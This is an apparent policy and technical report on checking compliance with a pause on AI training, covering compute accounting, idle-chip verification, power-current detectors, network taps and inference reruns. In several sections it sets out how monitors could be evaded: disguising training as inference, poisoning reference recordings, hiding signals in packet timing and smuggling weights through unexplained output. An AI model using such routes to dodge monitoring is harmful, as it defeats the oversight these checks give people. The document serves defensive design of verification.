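Power meters avoid this guess but require a larger one, about how much energy each operation used. Kimpson and colleagues measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that this energy varies widely with the format of the numbers and with the data, so the same amount of electricity can support a little computing or a lot. In tests where the verifier had a trusted meter and knew the number format of the declared work, they could hide work equal to 41% of a machine's capacity. They calculated that the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format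 than the declared work.

The upper figure fell to 34% when they assumed that the verifier could rerun the declared work on its own chips and observe how fast the developer's chips were running. No method for observing this speed is ready for use. The figure fell to 5.9% only with further assumptions about the kind of work the developer might hide and the state of the machine. Total electricity use alone is therefore far too rough a measure for an account that aims to leave only a few percent unexplained.

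A verifier may learn more from the pattern of power use over time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on permitted work alone, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings of prohibited training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all data entering and leaving a data center and requiring the declared work to match them.

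### What the last five percent could train

For rented chips, the cloud company can supply most of the figures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that multiply the chip's maximum speed, its utilization, the seconds it was active, and the number of chips. The company would then compare the result with the hours it billed. Cloud companies would also need to share information with each other, since a customer could divide its work among several.

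The same multiplication shows how much a nearly complete account leaves open. For 100,000 chips with a maximum of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds, it gives

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the verifier accounts for 95% of this compute, the other 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as 5,000 chips could do by training for the whole 90 days. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as the work of thousands of chips over several months, so the unexplained 5% would itself be large-scale.

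Many kinds of training fit into the compute left unaccounted for. The table takes the sizes for the named models from Shavit and uses the six-FLOP rule to calculate those for the two examples with 100 billion weights.

| Training | Size in FLOP | Share of the 90-day total | Times it fits into the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of a model with 100 billion weights on 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 0.02% | About 260 |
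| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.1% | About 50 |
| Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.2% | 27 |
| PaLM, a 2022 model from Google | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.8% | 6 |
| A new model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.9% | 2 |
| A projected model with 280 billion weights, trained like Chinchilla | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.2% | 1 |
| A projected model with a trillion weights, trained like Chinchilla | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 41% | 0 |

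A 95% account could therefore rule out the training of a new model of the largest size in the table, at least on the listed chips, but not the training of a mid-sized model or further training of an existing one. Further training is the more serious gap, because OpenAI's August pause concerned reinforcement learning on models it had already built.

The remainder is an upper limit, and a developer might struggle to use all of it. The chips in a large run exchange results constantly, so scattered spare minutes on thousands of chips would be of little use for that kind of training. Small experiments, or a model's many separate attempts at a task in reinforcement learning, would suit this time better. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that small pieces of work can also add up to a large run if the results of one feed into the next. It suggests forcing a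 delay between them, perhaps of months when they run one after another.

On the other hand, the true remainder may be larger than 5%, because the verifier checks only a sample of the declared work. If it checks 59 random chip-hours and finds none false, the sampling rule above gives 95% confidence that less than 5% of the declared hours are false. Showing with the same confidence that less than 1% are false takes about 300 clean checks, and less than 0.1% takes about 3,000. A verifier that stops at 59 has to allow for nearly another 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden training. If 5,000 chips were missing and worked at the same rate, they would add a further 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

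The parties to a pause might tolerate no more than 10²³ FLOP of undeclared training. With 100,000 chips running for 90 days, the verifier would have to account for 99.97% of their capacity, which is well beyond any method described so far. Reducing the capacity would be easier. If the developer switched off 90,000 of the chips and the verifier could confirm that they stayed off, leaving 5% of the other 10,000 chips' capacity unaccounted for would allow 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared training. A shorter pause would also reduce the unaccounted capacity. Over two weeks, 5% of the full 100,000 chips' capacity is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than PaLM's training used.

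### Audited disclosures of compute use

Interest in this kind of accounting grew during 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with a list of possible regulations in *How to pace the US frontier*.

By November, Lifland had settled on a first step he calls verified compute allocation disclosures. A company would regularly report how it divides its computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. An outside auditor would have to confirm that the visible computing is divided as reported and that the company has no other computing. Those tasks correspond to verified use and undeclared chips in the capacity inequality.

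Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out the steps a week after Lifland's article:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Depending on the job, the log also names the model, code or data.
2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100.
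3. People and AI systems classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable. The company also estimates how much of its computing was idle.
4. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of randomly chosen projects.
5. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, 64% of a company's computing goes to research and development that makes AI more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safeguards, and 4% to other research. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training. The last 7% is idle. If the auditor couldn't confirm that these chips were idle, they alone would exceed the 5% remainder in the earlier calculation.

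Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of this system is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead them, but nobody has yet run such a system. Two of their biggest worries are computing that is missing from the company's own records and capability research that the company has miscategorized. They warn that both can arise without outright lying, because a company under pressure to report a low number will tend to settle doubtful cases in its own favor. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a blog post that presents the same plan, they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

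Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule being enforced. Larsen and Dean want companies to limit capability research to 15% of their computing. If the error is a share of all computing, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. That would be a substantial violation, but less than a third of the 66% in their example of a company that is not slowing down. An audit with this error could therefore show that a company had shifted most of its computing to other uses.

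Accounting for a company's computing to within 6% could not show that it had stopped training. For the 100,000 chips in the earlier calculation, a 6% error would leave the equivalent of 6,000 chips free throughout the pause. In 90 days they could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train three new models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. The company could also use them for experiments to improve its training methods, which take far less computing than training a finished model. Lifland considers such experiments a reason not to restrict only large training runs, because companies would accumulate unused improvements and then advance suddenly when large runs resumed.

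## Checking that idle chips are idle

An account of a developer's computing always includes some idle chips, and the verifier can count them as harmless only if it can confirm they did nothing. In Dean and Larsen's example, idle chips made up 7% of a company's computing, and they would make up far more in a pause that left most chips switched off. Idleness is the easiest claim about a chip to check because any activity is a violation, so the verifier doesn't need to work out what the activity was.

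### Switching off and sealing

A chip can't train a model without electricity, so inspectors can disconnect a rack from its power supply and network and seal the connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras if they were given access.

Seals alone would be a weak safeguard against a state. MIRI thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, if ever, so it assumes that cameras, sensors or guards from diverse backgrounds would also monitor the equipment.

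Electricity meters provide a further check, which works much better for chips that are off than for chips that are idle. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for large computing centers, reports that one idle server with AI chips still drew about 690 watts. At that rate, 10,000 idle servers would draw 6.9 megawatts. If ten of them started training and drew 10 kilowatts each, the total would rise by about 93 kilowatts, or 1.3%, which a verifier could easily mistake for ordinary variation. If all 10,000 servers were supposed to be off, the same ten would draw 100 kilowatts when the meter should show almost nothing. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the verifier can also compare the cooling with the meter reading to help reveal any power reaching the building through a line the verifier didn't know about.

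Metering every server separately makes small changes easier to find. *INSIGHT-HPC* describes a test in which 130 watts were added to an idle server's draw for four hours, and the system raised an alert that covered exactly those four hours. However, that server's operator was not trying to deceive anyone. Kimpson and colleagues assume that a dishonest operator controls the machine's idle states, so the verifier can't subtract a known idle level from the reading and treat the rest as work.

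Cutting the power is therefore the best option for a long pause. But a developer may want to keep spare chips ready for a surge in customers, or may object to dismantling a cluster for a two-week pause. Those chips need a check that works while the power is on.

### Filling the memory

Training needs memory for the weights, the gradients and intermediate results. A verifier can prevent training by filling that memory with something else. In the simplest version, the verifier sends each chip enough random data to fill about 99% of its memory and asks for the data back at the end of the pause. Random data can't be compressed, so the chip can make room for training only by discarding some of the data, which it then can't return.

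Evidence that a chip wasn't used for training must be something that training would destroy. Data stored in the chip's memory meets this condition, because a developer that overwrites the data with weights can no longer return it.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so filling 99% leaves 0.8 GB. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per weight, so the free space could hold a model with about 50 million weights. The model in the earlier examples is 2,000 times larger. One theoretical loophole is that some programs can calculate in memory that is already full, as long as they restore the contents afterwards. Computer scientists call this catalytic computation, and it seems unlikely to help much with training.

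A bigger problem is that the prover could store the data elsewhere. Getting it back intact at the end doesn't show the verifier that it stayed on the chip throughout. Sending the data also takes time, about 13 minutes to fill one H100 over a link that carries 0.1 GB per second.

A second version deals with both problems by asking frequent, timed questions:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed, s. The chip expands it, through a deliberately slow calculation, into a file F(s) that fills its memory.
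2. The verifier sends a new short question, q. The chip quickly expands q into a string G(q) of the same length as the file.
3. The chip multiplies the two bit by bit, adds up the results, and reports whether the sum is odd or even:

answer = G(q) · F(s) mod 2

4. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took, then sends another question.

Any bit of the file can affect the answer, so a chip that has discarded a large part has to calculate that part again. The verifier sets a deadline that an honest chip can meet and a cheating chip can't:

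time to answer from memory < deadline < time to rebuild or fetch the missing data

A guess is right half the time, but the chance of correctly guessing 20 answers in a row is about one in a million. If the questions follow each other closely enough, the check uses up the chip's processing time as well as its memory, leaving no time for other work.

Rough figures for an H100 look promising. The chip can read its whole memory in about 24 milliseconds. If a tenth of the file were on a disk that delivers 10 GB per second, fetching that part would take 800 milliseconds. Fetching even 1% would take 80 milliseconds. But these figures leave out the time for the calculation itself, and the server's ordinary processor (CPU) might do part of that calculation. A question based on multiplying large matrices would be safer, because AI chips do this far faster than CPUs. The protocol still needs a trial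 on real H100s to show whether the difference in response times is large enough.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) came closest to running such a trial in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They put a block of random data in a chip's memory and sent the chip questions at random moments, up to two minutes apart. To answer, the chip had to read the block in an unpredictable order, which takes longer if the data has moved to the server's main memory. They tested two generations of Nvidia chips, including the H100's. The test doesn't fill the memory because it is meant to run alongside normal work. They describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

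They also tried using up a chip's processing time with puzzles. On an older chip, the T4, puzzles took longer to solve when a language model was running at the same time, and a 9 GB model slowed them more than a 2 GB one. However, solving times for this kind of puzzle vary a lot by chance, so the verifier needs many measurements, and solving puzzles constantly uses a lot of power. Filling the memory makes more sense for chips that may sit idle for months.

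### Help from another machine

A chip could pass a memory check with help from another machine. To make this harder, Monfared and colleagues add a test based on rounding errors, which differ between types of chip. It can reveal that the wrong type of chip answered, but it can't distinguish two chips of the same type.

The verifier can limit this problem by checking all the declared chips at the same time. A chip that stores data for its neighbor then has no room for its own. Only undeclared machines could help a declared chip pass the check, and an undeclared chip can't train while it is being used this way.

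Timing could also reveal whether a server is using another server's memory. MIRI estimates that reading a server's own memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, and that fetching data from another server's memory adds 1,000 to 2,000. The measurement error in a well-tuned system should be about a tenth of that delay. But Naci Cankaya, who wrote MIRI's paper, knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most earlier methods need a measuring device very close to the memory, which could mean one for every server.

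Idle chips don't need to exchange data with other machines, so inspectors can unplug the network cables and connect only the verifier's device. This is easier than precise timing, and MIRI accepts it as an alternative.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A verifier can check that a device's memory contains nothing else by filling it with known data. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed a protocol of this kind, called a proof of secure erasure, for devices that might be infected with malware. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) explains that the verifier first sends the device a fresh random value as large as its memory. If the device can prove it stored the whole value, it has no room left for the malware.

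*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) reports that Perito and Tsudik argued that erasing memory is a form of attestation, meaning a check on what a device contains. Both can guarantee that malware is absent, but with erasure the verifier doesn't need to know what the malware looks like. Likewise, a verifier that fills a chip's memory doesn't need to recognize a hidden training run.

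The original argument for the protocol's security was informal and didn't specify what the hash function had to do. Most later protocols of this kind also assumed that the device couldn't get outside help. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, point out that a device can easily defeat such protocols if it can have another device compute the proof. They designed three protocols and proved them secure even when the device has outside help.

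### Wiping AI servers

Engineers at Amodo Design have begun to adapt one of these protocols to AI servers. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a prototype that fills memory with labels, each of which is a hash of its own position and several earlier labels. The verifier sends a short seed and later asks for labels at random positions. It needs to calculate only the parts of the pattern it will ask about, so it doesn't have to store a full copy.

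The server must answer within one millisecond. Its CPU can do 40.9 million hashes per second, or about 40,900 in that time. The engineers therefore ask only for labels that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate, so a server that has deleted one can't rebuild it in time.

This security takes a lot of computation because most of the labels the machine produces are only steps towards the final ones. In one design, filling 130 GiB of memory needed 4.4 billion final labels, which required 9.1 trillion hashes and would have taken the CPU 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections greatly reduced the work. An estimate by samdorey puts the time to wipe all the volatile memory in one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system at 43 minutes.

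That estimate comes from hashing speeds on a server with H200 chips. The only machine the engineers report wiping was a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. They erased more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory and all of an attached disk.

Disks are the main obstacle on large servers. A 1 TB disk took about 95 minutes to fill, because its write speed dropped sharply after the first 12 GiB. At that rate, the 15 TB in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours. The machine also has to wipe everything at once, or data could be moved ahead of the wipe. This includes memory in other equipment, such as network switches, which the engineers have not yet worked out how to wipe.

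Some memory always remains unwiped, because the machine needs a minimal operating system to carry out the wipe. Samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GiB per machine. At close to 1 GiB each, about 190 machines would together have enough unwiped memory to hold the weights of the 100-billion-weight model, which take up 200 GB at two bytes each. An agreement should therefore limit the unwiped memory across a whole cluster as well as on each machine.

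Wiping can also limit hidden training on chips that go back to work afterwards. A hidden run has to start again if a wipe destroys the only copy of its weights. The cluster of 10,000 chips in the earlier examples would need 17 days for a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With a complete wipe every day, no hidden run could get further than one day's work. This limit holds only if nothing survives the wipe, including on the disks, and no checkpoint leaves the cluster between wipes. If each wipe took 43 minutes, the cluster would lose 3% of its time. One way to avoid wiping 15 TB per system every day would be to store permitted files on separate machines that the verifier also monitors.

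### Measuring the current

A verifier can check a chip without interrupting it by putting a sensor on its power cable. Chips already report their own power use, but *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) warns that the operator's software reads these figures and could forge them or replay old ones. The paper instead uses a Rogowski coil, a loop around the cable that picks up changes in the current. The verifier can own the coil and doesn't need access to the operator's software, but it needs access to the building and probably a constant presence there.

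Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one H200 chip in five-second stretches as it ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training stands out mainly because the chip's current dips briefly when the weights are updated, a step limited by memory speed.

They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested a detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the hardest. Adding a rule that detects the dip raised the last figure to at least 98%. These disguises would achieve little on a chip that is supposed to be idle, because inference is also a violation there.

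A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work. Kimpson instead trained a detector only on permitted work, in this case idling and inference, so that it flags anything unusual. He recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current under idle, inference and training workloads. The detection rate was at least 99.9%, even for training disguised in five different ways. When run as a continuous monitor, the detector also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference on the same chip. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, and there was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

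These results are excellent, but an operator that could study the monitor might find a better disguise than the five tested. The verifier must also be able to trust the reference recording of permitted work.

If the recording is incomplete, the verifier finds out quickly. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor learns to treat a training chip's current as normal and may not raise an alarm during hidden training later. It also raises no alarm during permitted work, so it appears to be working perfectly.

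The verifier therefore has to control the recording. It could wipe the machine first, start the permitted work itself, and keep the chip disconnected from everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that temporary access to the developer's code would supply correctly labeled examples. After the recording, the verifier should run some training of its own and confirm that the alarm goes off. Recording an idle chip is simpler because the verifier only has to make sure that the chip does nothing.

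### Thousands of false alarms

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip. For 100,000 chips, the same rate would give

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour

or roughly 3.8 million over a two-week pause. This is only a rough illustration, since a single alarm says little about the true rate. If alarms occur at random, the 95% range for 100,000 chips runs from about 290 to 63,000 an hour. The declared work also included inference, so the rate for idle chips alone could be quite different.

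Switching chips off is the simplest way to reduce the number of alarms. If 90,000 of the chips had no power, the other 10,000 would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour.

The verifier could also wait for repeated alarms. A chip that trains for an hour should set off the monitor again and again, whereas a false alarm may be over in seconds. If false alarms on each chip are independent and occur once every 8.8 hours on average, the effect of a stricter rule on 100,000 chips is dramatic:

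| Alarms required on one chip within an hour | Chips flagged by mistake each hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 10,700 |
| 2 | About 600 |
| 3 | About 22 |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 |

In practice the reduction would probably be smaller, because an unusual but permitted workload may cause several alarms in a row. A stricter rule would also miss short bursts of training.

Large training runs use many chips at once, so the verifier could look for alarms that coincide. Suppose each server has eight chips and the verifier responds only when at least three of them raise an alarm in the same minute. If false alarms were independent, they would trigger a response about once every three and a half hours across all 12,500 servers. A shared cause, such as a disturbance in the power supply, would make these false responses more common.

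Combining different kinds of evidence also helps avoid false alarms. In another test of *INSIGHT-HPC*, a new job pushed a server's power use from 690 watts to bursts of about 915. The first stage of the system reacted, but later stages found that the workload was routine and the readings were physically consistent, so it raised no alarm. A verifier would need independent evidence for the second stage, because a dishonest operator could falsify its job records. A memory check would suit idle chips well. After an alarm, the verifier could request the chip's random data and send an inspector only if the response was late or wrong.

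Even a noisy monitor can help inspectors decide where to look. In the earlier example of a year-long secret run, 314 of 100,000 chips were training. Inspecting 100 chips at random would have about a 27% chance of including at least one of them. Suppose the monitor flags all 314 in a given hour, along with 10,700 chips that were not training. About 3% of the flagged chips were then training, and inspecting 100 flagged chips at random gives about a 94% chance of finding at least one that was. This assumes that an inspector can tell whether a chip has been training, for example from the contents of its memory.

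The parties also need to agree in advance what happens after an alarm. MIRI warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if a developer can explain away every alarm as a malfunction, the monitor no longer deters cheating. MIRI therefore recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a clear finding of either technical error or malice.

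## Checking that working chips do only permitted work

If products stay online during a pause, the chips that serve customers have to stay on, with a model in their memory. The verifier then has to find out whether those chips are doing anything else. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed its research, serving customers takes 51% of the computing, so about half of the company's account of its computing would depend on checks of working chips.

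The tools for these checks are not ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) expects that if countries agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Better tools would let them turn the data centers back on. He writes as a non-expert, but specialists have not made much more progress. MIRI's design for monitoring working chips is still a draft, and MIRI is asking for corrections.

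### Following one answer through the check

The main proposals are to regenerate a random sample of a model's outputs. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, and the model replies with 500 tokens.

A network tap, a device that copies the signal on a cable without interrupting it, records the exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design with taps on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. A passive splitter diverts some of the light from an optical cable to the tap, which separately hashes the incoming contract and the outgoing summary. MIRI wants taps that nobody can reprogram. Ideally, each would consist of several units from different suppliers, so that the verifier could compare their hashes and detect tampering with any one of them.

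The verifier receives the signed hashes. The developer keeps the contract and the summary, and also has to log whatever it needs to repeat the work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a similar system for catching thieves who smuggle a model's weights out in its replies. Its server logs the exact release of the model, the version of the code and the random seed. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random, so the same seed is needed to repeat the same draws.

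Later, the verifier picks this summary for a check. The developer must not be able to predict the choice, or it could hide data in replies that nobody will examine. The developer, for its part, won't want the verifier to pick whichever customers look interesting. A coin-flip protocol prevents both. Each side chooses a secret number and gives the other its hash. Then both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides which reply they check. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's.

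The developer now loads the contract, the summary and the log onto computers in a sealed room with no outside connection. The computers check the contract and the summary against the tap's hashes, so the developer can't substitute a more innocent-looking exchange. They also confirm that the model is on the list of permitted models, for instance by comparing its hash with one the developer published before the pause. Then they rerun the model on the contract with the recorded seed.

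If the new summary matches the one the customer received, the permitted model and the contract fully account for the data that left the building. Only the result leaves the room, in a form both sides agreed on beforehand. A mismatch can be innocent, so the system for detecting weight theft starts a deeper audit only when the differences exceed a set statistical threshold.

The subset argument doesn't apply to this check because the developer no longer decides what the verifier sees. If the developer sends out the results of secret work, the taps record hashes of those results, and the developer has to explain any hash the verifier picks.

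### Whose computers do the rerunning

Both sides have reasons to distrust the sealed room. The developer has to bring in trade secrets and customers' private messages, and computers built by the verifier might leak them. If the developer builds the computers instead, they might fake the result.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, offers three solutions. The developer can rerun the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier can rerun it inside an enclosure that the developer controls. Alternatively, the developer can provide a zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never handles the data.

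MIRI would divide the job between ordinary AI chips, which would do the heavy computing, and much smaller devices, which would do the hashing, compare the results and control what leaves the room. It treats every chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it domestically. Each side could build its own small devices and rely only on those.

MIRI wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It also wants installation to take weeks or months, not years. Nobody has built such a system, but these goals rule out some otherwise attractive solutions, such as waiting for a new generation of AI chips with trustworthy monitors inside.

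### Signals outside the text

Rerunning the model checks only the words of a reply. It would not reveal a message hidden in the timing of the data packets or in the headers that tell the network where to send them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore proposes routing all traffic through a gateway that removes such signals. A demonstration device would take a small team of engineers an estimated few months to build, with comparatively cheap parts. MIRI would add sensors for suspicious radio signals and sounds from the servers. These would send the verifier only an alarm, so they would reveal little about the developer's work.

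A determined state could build a replica of the system and practice against it in secret. MIRI acknowledges this, but points out that an attacker would still have to get past every layer at once, each time it tried. It would also have to keep the monitors producing plausible hashes, since the verifier would notice if they stopped. This should deter a covert adversary, which cannot risk even one failure.

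### Getting the same words twice

Rerunning a model raises the same rounding problem as rechecking a training run. Rounding differences can't build up over thousands of training steps, because inference doesn't change the weights. But a tiny difference can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. An honest rerun of the contract summary might therefore match the original for 200 words and then diverge.

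Much of this variation comes from batching. To save time, a server processes requests from many customers together, and the batch size changes from moment to moment. A different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the results.

One remedy is to fix the order of operations. Two AI companies, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, already do this in their production training runs. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead, and Thinking Machines reports 5%. The overhead could be higher for a large commercial service tuned for speed.

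Another remedy is to record the batch size and leave the order unchanged. If the verifier also knows the chips, the software versions, the weights and how the developer divided the model among its chips, it can reproduce the rounding exactly. The developer has to log only one extra whole number each time it runs the model, which adds almost no overhead. Software on an ordinary processor can imitate the rounding of an AI chip, so the sealed room may not need the same hardware as the data center. Once the log contains all this, the developer can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding error.

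### Unexplained information

The ICML paper's method works even when matches are imperfect. All traffic from the developer's computers passes through a verifier-controlled device that records commitments to the encrypted data. The developer then has to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the permitted work predicts each token, the less room there is in the output for the results of other work.

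Information theory provides a way to measure that room. For each token,

unexplained information = −log₂ p bits

where p is the probability that the permitted computation assigns to the token that the developer actually sent. If the rerun predicts the token with certainty, p is 1 and the unexplained information is zero. A token with a probability of 98% leaves 0.03 bits, and one with a probability of 0.1% leaves about 10. If the rerun gave no clue at all and the developer could choose freely among 100,000 tokens, each would leave about 17 bits, or roughly two bytes.

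To smuggle out data, a developer has to send tokens that depend on that data, and permitted work would be unlikely to produce those tokens. The verifier can add up the bits that permitted work doesn't explain in a random sample of replies, then estimate the most data that could be hidden in all the replies together, without having to find or decode the message. The estimate is less reliable if the developer concentrates the hidden data in very few replies, because a random sample will probably miss them.

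Early prototypes have reportedly left about 1% of the output unexplained. One analyst has suggested that a pause requires either lowering that figure below 0.01% or accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computation. For example, a data center that sends out a million tokens a second, at two bytes each, outputs 2 MB per second. The weights of the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier examples take up 200 GB, so sending them out hidden in the unexplained output would take about 116 days at 1% and about 32 years at 0.01%.

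| Unexplained share of output | Room for hidden data | Total over two weeks | Time to send out the 200 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 KB per second | 24 GB | 116 days |
| 0.01% | 200 bytes per second | 240 MB | 32 years |

At 1%, the check would keep a whole new model of this size from leaving during a two-week pause, but not during a four-month pause. Smaller results are harder to contain. Some methods of further training store their changes to a model in a compact file. A 250 MB file of this kind could leave in about three and a half hours at 1%, but would need two weeks at 0.01%. A short description of a better training method could leave under either limit. The stricter threshold is therefore reasonable for protecting models, but no realistic threshold would contain everything a developer might learn from a secret experiment.

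### What the chips did with the rest of their time

A correct answer shows that the model ran, but not how busy the chip was before and after. Suppose customers keep the earlier cluster of 10,000 chips busy for 60% of a two-week pause. Every reply comes from a permitted model, so every sampled reply passes the check. The cluster could use the remaining 40% of the time to do 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, nearly a third of the work needed to train the 100-billion-weight model from scratch.

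A limit on unexplained output wouldn't necessarily make that training pointless, because the developer could keep the new weights on its own disks in the building until the pause ended. The verifier therefore also has to account for the chips' time and for what is in their memory.

To estimate how much chip time the declared work needs, the verifier can start from the recorded traffic. Inference takes about two FLOP per weight per token, so a service that produces a million tokens a second from a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, 500 chips could do that. A developer might reasonably say that it needs 1,000, because chips that write text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and must also process the customers' questions. But if 500 were enough, the other 500 could do 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP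 of training in two weeks, slightly less than GPT-3 took. The verifier should therefore measure how long the declared work takes on the same type of chip instead of accepting the developer's estimate.

If the verifier accounted for exactly 95% of the whole cluster's computation over two weeks, the same 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP would be unaccounted for. The 95% threshold would therefore prevent anyone from secretly training a large new model on this cluster, but would leave enough computation for a good deal of further training. The threshold becomes much weaker on a larger cluster or over a longer pause.

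Demand also varies during the day, so even an honest developer has spare chips at night. The developer could move its customers' work onto fewer chips and switch off the rest, or the verifier could check the spare chips with the memory-filling questions and current sensors developed for idle chips.

Another gap is that different computations can produce the same words, so a chip that produced the expected reply with less computation would have time left over. MIRI suggests also recording hashes of the intermediate numbers the model calculates while producing each token. These are much harder to imitate than the words, especially if the verifier supplies fresh random values that the chip has to mix into them.

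MIRI says that a system able to detect permitted models doing forbidden work could also detect secret training, provided that rerunning the work explains the contents of the chips' memory as well as the network traffic. MIRI doubts that rough totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, are enough to catch secret development. A pause in which models keep serving customers therefore needs both an account of chip time and reruns of sampled work.

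### Slowing the connections between racks

A large training run uses many racks of chips that have to exchange results constantly, while inference needs far less communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes using this difference to make training impractical without rerunning any computation.

The high-speed cables between racks carry about 400 GB per second. Governments could have them disconnected and replaced with links at internet speed, such as 100 MB per second. Or they could use taps to verify a limit of around 100 KB per second, since today's AI agents mainly need to send text. In ordinary training, the racks may have to exchange an update as large as the model itself at every step. For a model of 200 GB, the effect would be drastic:

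| Connection between racks | Time to transfer one 200 GB update |
|---|---|
| 400 GB per second | Half a second |
| 100 MB per second | 33 minutes |
| 100 KB per second | 23 days |

The real slowdown would be smaller, because developers can compress updates and exchange them less often. A hundredfold reduction would cut 23 days to about five and a half hours, still very slow for a process that needs many thousands of steps. Researchers have published little about how well such methods work across the thousands of racks in a leading data center.

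A speed limit also does not prevent training inside a single rack. A rack has roughly the computing power of 100 H100 chips. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the rack can do about 5 × 10²² FLOP in two weeks and 3 × 10²³ in 90 days, about as much as GPT-3's training took. A developer with 100 racks could do 100 such training runs at once. The tightest limit would also disrupt legitimate services that produce images or video.

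Even so, the method has a large practical advantage because the verifier needs to know only how much data passes through a cable. The developer doesn't have to reveal any model, code or customer message. Governments could introduce speed limits while engineers were still building the sealed rooms, and keep them afterwards as a second safeguard.

### Proving an answer instead of rerunning it

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would make the sealed room unnecessary. The developer commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a particular reply, without revealing the weights. Until recently, such proofs seemed too slow to be practical. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) describes zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

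In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a much faster prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Its main use would be to assure customers that they are getting the model they asked for and not a cheaper substitute, but Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

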